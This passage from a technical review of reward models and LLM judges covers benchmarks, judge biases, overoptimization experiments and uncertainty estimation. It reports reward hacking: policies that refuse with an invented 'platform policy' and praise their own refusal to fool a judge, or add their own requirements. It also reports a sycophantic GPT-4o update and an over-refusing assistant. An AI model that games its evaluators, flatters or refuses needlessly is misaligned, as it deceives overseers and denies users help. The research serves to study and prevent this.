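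The benchmark tests whether a model picks the correct answer, which is not always the one people prefer. The concise answers to general-knowledge prompts average 40 tokens, and the formatted ones more than 400. Some people would reasonably prefer a detailed explanation with one small mistake to a single correct sentence. That is a weaker excuse for the low scores in math and code, where one mistake can make the whole answer useless.

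### When the request changes what counts as good

In RM-Bench, the correct answer should win regardless of who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tests whether a predictor can change its standard to suit the prompt. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to the same request that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a more specific prompt for each answer, so that each prompt has a different best answer among the four.

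In one set of answers defining armed robbery, a terse, formal definition is best for someone who asks for the precise legal meaning, while a longer, chatty explanation is best for someone preparing a community safety workshop for teenagers. A predictor that always prefers longer answers, or always prefers shorter ones, must get one of these prompts wrong.

The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, each with its original prompt and two paraphrases. The "same ranking" column shows how often a predictor ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings.

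| Predictor | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

Even the best predictors chose the intended answer only about half the time. The large language model was about as accurate as the much smaller reward model, but its rankings were far less stable. Some of that instability comes from asking for a complete ranking at once, since four answers can appear in 24 orders. When the language model scored answers one at a time, its rankings matched in 40% of cases, but its accuracy on pairs fell to 58%.

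Because language models wrote both the answers and the prompts, some prompts may not single out the intended answer. Zhou and Li used other models to filter out bad items and inspected a fifth of the sets by hand, so unclear prompts are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Their test also makes the task easier by stating in the prompt what the user wants. When the standard changes with no sign in the prompt, as it does between Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness raters, even a perfect reader could not tell which standard applies.

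### Good results at home, poor results elsewhere

The shift between real datasets can be larger than any of these controlled changes. Le and colleagues studied this shift in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. Researchers use this setup to imitate a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model first learned from half of the human labels in HelpSteer3. It then labeled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned from those labels. For comparison, another copy of the larger model learned from the original human labels. All three had seen only HelpSteer3 when the researchers tested them on other helpfulness datasets:

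| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Large model, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Large model, human labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

The large model trained on weak labels beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than chance on Anthropic's comparisons. The change of dataset was the main reason, since the model trained on human labels also fell by 18 points. A model trained on Anthropic's own data scored 72.6% there, 18.2 points higher than the model trained on weak labels. Changing datasets accounts for 11.7 points of that gap and the weaker labels for 6.6 (the figures are rounded). Averaged over all the transfers in the study, the gap was 6.4 points, of which the weaker labels accounted for 1.2.

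Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general knowledge from pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR, therefore adds a penalty when the larger model's internal representations move far from where they started. This raised the model's accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 61.2%, slightly higher than training on human labels without the penalty. The average improvement was smaller, with the gap shrinking from 6.4 points to 5.5. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty did worse on Anthropic's data than its teacher.

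The experiment doesn't show which kind of shift causes the loss. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic's, its preferred answers are about seven times as long, and different people labeled them under different rules. But a developer who downloads a finished reward model usually faces all of these changes at once.

### Position, length and self-preference in LLM judges

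Features unrelated to quality can sway a prompted judge's verdicts, even though it has no training comparisons that a new pair could differ from. Stronger judges are generally less sensitive to the order of the answers, but not reliably less biased toward long ones.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed 21 judges each pair in both orders and recorded how often they chose the first slot. An unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Other frontier and reasoning models were generally toward the lower end of that range. A judge can average 50% and still be affected by order if it favors the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

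The direction of the bias varies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges favored the first slot on average for all five criteria and in all five languages. On English pairs, they chose the first slot in both orders 19% of the time and the second slot in both orders 2% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong bias toward the second slot in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders on 908 pairs of summaries. Of these, it chose the second slot both times on 794 and the first slot both times on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs and leaned only slightly toward the second slot.

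Position matters most when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Evaluators can run both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, which is often reasonable for such close pairs. Running both orders does not protect against other effects of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that grade answers with a rubric. Changing only an ordering choice in the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

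Larger judges do not always have less length bias. *PRIMEAPE* measures this bias relative to people, which is the right comparison because people also tend to prefer longer answers. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 9.9 points more, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B favored them 1.9 points less. The small model is not necessarily the better judge, since a judge with erratic verdicts will also show little preference for length. Leaving out three judges that often failed to give valid verdicts raised the average bias from 4.7 points to 6.5.

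Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, is harder to measure because the answers a judge ranks first may be the best ones (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the rank other judges give the same answer, and subtracts the effect of the answer's position. By this measure, a model shows self-preference if it ranks its own answers higher than other judges do, whether those answers are strong or weak.

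Hiding authors' names is a sensible precaution, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that such labels can push verdicts in either direction. But it may not prevent all self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* cites work linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, which does not depend on a label. It also cites a finding that judges favor models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another developer may not be enough either.

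### Do larger and cleaner datasets solve the problem?

If shortcuts come from flawed data, better data should remove them. The strongest evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million and trained eight ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on them. The first Skywork models used about 80,000 pairs.

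The selection had two stages. In the first, people checked labels with the help of search engines and other tools, and language models labeled similar pairs, using the checked ones as examples. This stage focused on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In the second, reward models and language models automatically filtered the remaining millions of pairs.

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, but training on about 290,000 selected pairs produced a model that beat the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times as large. In one test, relabeling by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when the annotators also had guidelines for each pair and tools for checking facts. This is plausibly because annotators who do not check facts are swayed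 by polished writing, and the model learns the same bias from their labels.

The results on style are impressive, but they do not extend equally to other shifts:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, same style | RM-Bench, hard | RMGAP, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 74.7% | 46.6% | 64.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 86.5% | 68.0% |

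The new Llama model gained 40 points on the hard RM-Bench pairs and beat DeepSeek-R1's 78.9% without writing out any reasoning. An experimental version reached 93.5% after the team reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them back. So the failure on hard pairs in 2024 was not an inherent limit of reward models that give each answer one score.

A Qwen model of the same size trained on the same 26 million pairs did much worse, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. That Qwen model also did 14 points worse on verbose math solutions than on concise ones. Cleaner data seems to have replaced the old preference for length with a milder preference for brevity, at least in math.

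The new Llama model gained only about 3 points on RMGAP. One reason may be that the second stage of data selection kept many pairs because their labels agreed with a reward model trained on the human-checked data. This removes mistakes, but it can also remove pairs where people had good reasons to prefer the response that model scored lower. The Qwen model's 57.3% accuracy on Chatbot Arena's coding votes fits this explanation but does not prove it. A developer whose users have different preferences from Skywork's annotators would still need comparisons from those users.

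## Training a model against an imperfect predictor

A benchmark tests the predictor on a fixed set of answer pairs, but training moves the policy toward the answers the predictor scores highest, including those it overrates. A predictor that is right on average can therefore be badly wrong about the answers that training favors.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose a predictor's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. This predictor picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, a fairly typical accuracy. If we sample 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, its score is on average about 2.5 points above a typical answer's, but its quality is only about 1.25 points above. The errors average zero across all answers, but choosing the highest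 score favors answers with positive errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If *q* is the quality, *e* the error and *s* the score, all measured from their averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\; s$$

The fraction is one half in the example. True quality still rises with the score, however many answers the developer samples. Random errors of this sort make optimization less effective but do not make the answers worse.

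Answers get worse when the policy produces text unlike the predictor's training data. For example, a policy trained against a predictor that rewards length can keep raising its score by writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think such shifts away from the training data caused most of the declines they measured. They treat both effects as cases of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

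### The gold-model experiment

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of answers at many points in training, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

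The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and let the starting policy's average gold score be 0. Two simple formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, *a* describes how much optimization raises the gold score at first, and *b* describes how quickly those gains disappear.

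For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so *N* alone determines *d*. Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, which are made-up values:

| Answers sampled (N) | Distance *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at *d* = 2 and returns to zero at *d* = 4. Sampling 16 answers already gives 90% of the possible gain, and sampling several times as many answers as the peak requires lowers the reward only slightly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up in tests with up to 60,000.

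In reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at *d* = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence for the same improvement, so equal distances don't mean equal amounts of optimization under the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.

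Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while *b* fell steadily as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many did. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Only two policy sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

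A synthetic gold model cannot show everything that would happen with people. The labels always favored the answer it scored higher, so they contained none of the disagreement found among human raters. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared mistakes that people would not make, which would make overoptimization look milder than it is. Most importantly, a bad answer that the gold model scores highly counts as a good one. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a predictor, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

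### Checking one predictor with another

Bai and colleagues ran a related test with real human comparisons. They split the data in half and trained a predictor on each half. They then used one predictor as the reward for training a policy and the other to check that policy's scores. The two sets of scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the predictor used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that predictor's half of the data.

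Larger predictors were more robust. The team tried seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and policies trained against the small predictors eventually scored poorly on the largest one. Comparing two predictors' scores requires no new labels, and disagreement between them is a warning. Agreement is only weak evidence that the policy has improved, because the predictors can share errors. If raters in both halves of the data favored long answers, both scores would rise as the policy grew wordier.

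As a more direct check, crowdworkers compared versions of a policy from different stages of training. Their choices showed that the policy had improved, but significantly less than the predictor's scores implied. Some of that gap arose because the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policy, whereas the predictor scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written.

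An earlier version of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever someone expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness. Refusals are easy to learn and score well on harmlessness. The data also contained few examples of replies better than a refusal, because crowdworkers in the harmlessness task picked the more harmful reply at each turn and continued the conversation from it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

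### Policies that deceive LLM judges

Newer policies trained with LLM judges as the reward have found ways to manipulate the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned in writing before scoring. The researchers then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

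All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges became overoptimized. Most reached the maximum score from the judge they were trained against, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell, even when the largest judge was given grading criteria written by the gold judge.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores kept rising, but when the researchers read the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented "platform policy" against writing text. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the answer was over and added a note praising the refusal as correct.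 The gold judge gave the answer a 9. The policy used the same strategy throughout the 100 answers that the researchers inspected. The judge still failed to detect the trick after they rewrote its instructions several times to warn against it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard with a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's much stronger o3 at 86.8%. That policy added its own requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's. A developer relying on this benchmark would have concluded that both policies were excellent.

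The judges' accuracy does not explain the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge 87.8. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning scored 86.0, yet policies trained against it got low gold scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential to training an effective judge. The results also fit a less encouraging explanation: a judge trained to reason like the gold judge may share its weaknesses, so the same tricks work on both.

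### Stronger judges and incomplete criteria

A panel of judges from different developers is harder to fool in this way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions. For each question, a judge checked the answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as facts to mention. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the answers against the same criteria.

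Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had newly met according to the training judge, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| New credit the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
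| New credit the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

The stronger judge made a large difference, but a sizeable share of the new credit it gave was still undeserved. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, and accepted the right general topic when the criterion asked for a specific claim.

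The rubrics also caused a problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, rating the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% went to checking facts or penalizing unwanted content. A more accurate judge cannot fix this, because it would still apply the same rubrics. The researchers trained only one policy in each setting, so the exact figures could change with another run.

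### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge can have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. To study which ones matter, Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added biases to a judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They added half a point to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when the policy started gaining the bonus at the expense of quality.

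This happened in six of eight experiments, each with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The table shows the three cases from instruction-following training. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers early in training, with 1 meaning equally common. The policy scored 31.7 on a separate instruction-following test before training and 33.3 after training without any bonus.

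| Bonus for | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The policy found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes such features more common, which gives the policy more chances to find the bonus. Self-praise appeared last but lowered the score most, and a developer who stopped checking after 300 steps would have missed it.

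Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict before training starts which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. They studied judges that compare an answer to a math problem with a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers multiply how often the policy produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it. If a policy produces a trick in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the trick earns about 3.1 rewards in a batch of 256 answers. A second trick that appears in 0.5% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only about 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first one sooner.

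This rule picked the right trick in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred. Choosing the trick that the judge accepted most often would have been right in only 6. Exploitation occurred only on problems the policy could rarely solve. On these, a trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how hard a judge was to exploit. Of two related judges, policies exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in one run out of three. The more accurate judge accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

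Lyu and colleagues had to teach their policies the tricks first, because the original model almost never produced them. When they skipped this, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. Their method therefore shows which known trick is likely to appear first, but it cannot find tricks that nobody has thought to test.

Developers can sometimes fix a weakness in a judge once they see it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the judge wrongly accepted them. Adding a check on the style of the actions stopped this.

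### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on April 27 by changing the model's standing instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

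According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

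Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such problems even when the metrics look good.

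OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the different changes. If the explanation is right, the case shows a problem that a gold model cannot capture. The users' ratings were genuine, so even a perfect predictor of them would have rewarded some of the flattery.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty in the training objective. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, the measure of true quality. The penalty raised the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. In effect, it worked like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

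Liu, Yu and colleagues tested four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy was overoptimized with every one. Bai and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 and thought even that might be unnecessary. A penalty can still be useful for keeping a policy close to a model the developer trusts. But it treats useful and harmful changes alike, and a developer who doesn't know where true quality peaks cannot tell how strong to make it. (Ensembles and uncertainty penalties, which come later, instead target the answers whose scores are least reliable.)

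Early stopping requires a signal that quality has peaked, and the training judge's score does not provide one. In both of the weak-judge runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score was highest at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. Having the panel's three frontier models check every criterion is expensive, so the researchers developed a signal that needs only the policy. They show the policy the rubric and sample ten answers to each prompt, then measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it.

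Within each run, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. However, the signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

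### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the predictor on them. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week. To check that the benefit did not come only from having more data, they trained two policies with predictors that had each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first predictor used only comparisons from early models. The second used an even mix of those early comparisons, comparisons of answers selected by a predictor, and comparisons of answers from newly trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second predictor.

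The comparisons became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final predictor's accuracy was 74% on early comparisons, 70% on those with selected answers and 67% on those from the newest policies. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, which makes new comparisons less informative. The team partly countered this by collecting data from several versions of the policy at once.

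Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. If a developer divides the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward increases by

$$b\,d\,\log k$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same gain, 0.69*bd*, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. New data would not remove the loss from random errors, which the formula includes in *a*.

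*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds directly in a simulation, again with a gold model. It reports that overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimization than continuing from the latest policy.

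## Estimating how uncertain a prediction is

Developers can't make a predictor right about every pair, but they can try to identify the pairs it is likely to get wrong. The predicted probability alone is a poor guide because it mixes aleatoric uncertainty (people disagree) with epistemic uncertainty (too little data), and it can be high for the wrong response, as on the election pair. Researchers have therefore developed separate estimates of uncertainty, mostly of the epistemic kind.

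The table lists the main methods for trained predictors. The ensemble sizes come from *RewardUQ* (2026), in which researchers at ETH Zurich compared four of these methods.

| Method | What it computes | Extra cost per prediction | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Gap between the two scores | None | Mainly aleatoric |
| Ensemble of heads | Spread of the scores from 20 small output networks | Small, because all heads share one pass through the language model | Epistemic |
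| Ensemble of adapters | Spread of the scores from 8 lightly modified versions of the language model | One pass per adapter | Epistemic |
| Dropout sampling | Spread of the scores as random parts of the network switch off | 20 runs of the layers after the dropout | Epistemic |
| Bayesian linear head | How little the training comparisons constrain the score | One matrix multiplication | Epistemic |
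| Gaussian-process layer (SNGP) | Distance of the pair from the training pairs | One matrix multiplication | Epistemic, with the margin covering the aleatoric part |

### The margin

If a predictor is well calibrated, its margin already gives the chance of error. But the training loss does not make margins shrink on unfamiliar pairs, and the model LeVine and colleagues tested stayed confident on mildly corrupted summaries.

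Some reward models output a variance along with each score, to represent noise in people's judgments. Comparisons give little information about that variance. A score difference of 1 without noise predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored response 73% of the time. A difference of 2 predicts the same rate if the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so votes on a single pair cannot distinguish the two cases, however many people vote.

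### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a group of predictors that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights. Training should make their predictions agree where the comparisons provide enough evidence about which answer is better. Elsewhere, the predictors may keep some of their initial differences, so disagreement suggests that there was too little relevant data.

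Suppose member *k* gives the first answer a probability $p_k$, and the average over all *K* members is $\bar p$. The entropy $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ measures how undecided a probability is, from 0 at certainty to 0.69 at 50%. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the entropy of the average minus the members' own average entropy:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

If both members predict 50%, the result is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. A good ensemble should give this result for the evenly contested Hawaii posts. If one member predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the result is 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37.

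Reinforcement learning with several complete copies of a large reward model has to keep every copy in memory, which pushes developers toward smaller and less accurate models (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*). Ensemble members therefore usually share most of the network. In *RewardUQ*, the 20 heads are two-layer networks that take the same embedding as input, and a penalty can keep each head near its own random starting weights so that the heads stay different. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights throughout the language model, need more computing resources than heads but let each member form its own embedding.

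Dropout turns one trained network into an ensemble by switching off a random selection of its units on each run. *RewardUQ* applies dropout to a language model trained with direct preference optimization, where the reward comes from how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the starting model. Switching off 20 random selections of units just before the output layer gives 20 rewards per answer.

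### Disagreement that does not matter

Most ensemble methods measure the spread of each answer's score, and this can be badly misleading. Suppose three members score the same two answers:

| Member | Answer A | Answer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 0 |

All three members predict that 73% of people will prefer A, even though each answer's score looks very uncertain. The members differ only in the arbitrary constant that each adds to both scores. If a developer draws a range of two standard deviations around each average score, A's runs from −4 to 8 and B's from −5 to 7. These ranges overlap almost completely, so a rule based on overlap would treat the preference for A as uncertain even though all three members agree on it.

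One fix is to center the scores during training. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty proportional to the square of the pair's summed scores:

$$\gamma\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

Member 2's scores of 5 and 4 sum to 9, so they incur a large penalty, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same margin but sum to 0 and incur none. If all three members move to those values, the standard deviations fall to 0. *RewardUQ* calls the penalty crucial and often overlooked, although its own search for the best settings left it out for the heads on three of the ten base models. The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the members' scores can still diverge on new prompts.

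The other fix is to model the pair directly. Xu, Lu and colleagues use a pairwise model because its output is already a difference and has no free constant. Someone who already has a pointwise ensemble can get much of the benefit by subtracting the two scores within each member and measuring the spread of the differences, which is 0 in the example.

### Distance from the training data

A Bayesian linear head estimates uncertainty without training several members. It multiplies each number in the answer's embedding *z* by a weight and adds up the results. Instead of settling on one set of weights, it keeps a bell-shaped distribution over plausible ones, which narrows as comparisons accumulate. The version in *RewardUQ* adds up the differences between winning and losing embeddings in a matrix *H*, and uses it to calculate the uncertainty *u* of a new answer's score:

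$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i} (z_i^{w} - z_i^{l})(z_i^{w} - z_i^{l})^{\top}, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

The constant λ sets how wide the distribution is before any data arrive. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, λ is 1, and the answers in each of 99 training pairs differ by 1 in the first number and not in the second. The diagonal entries of *H* are then 100 and 1. A new answer with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1 because the training pairs give no information about the second weight.

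This estimate can have the same problem as a pointwise ensemble. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel out when one answer's embedding is subtracted from the other's. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that comparisons can identify only the weights that affect differences. The uncertainty about those prompt features therefore stays high, even though they cannot change any verdict. Using the difference between the two answers' embeddings in place of *z* removes the problem.

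Zhang, Ton and colleagues use a similar formula but build their matrix from the embeddings of individual answers, so the result measures how unfamiliar an answer is. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the language model needs. Their proof that the result bounds the error in the reward assumes an infinitely wide network, so evidence for real models has to come from experiments.

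A gold-model experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. As the policy trained, the gap between the two models' scores grew, and so did the estimated uncertainty. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did worse. On Reddit summaries, its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five members did not fix this. The two methods had similar total size, which makes the comparison fair for a developer with limited memory, but the ensemble's members were also weaker predictors. Because both the gap and the uncertainty grew during training, some of their correlation may reflect training time rather than an ability to identify particular bad answers.

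### SNGP

The spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) applies the idea of distance to whole pairs. In the pairwise model Xu, Lu and colleagues built with it, spectral normalization limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input, which is meant to keep distances inside the network meaningful. The model then applies 4,096 random cosine functions to its final representation of the pair, giving a list of numbers φ. The raw margin *g* is a weighted sum of these numbers.

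After training, one more pass through the training data builds a matrix Σ, which plays the same role as $H^{-1}$ above:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

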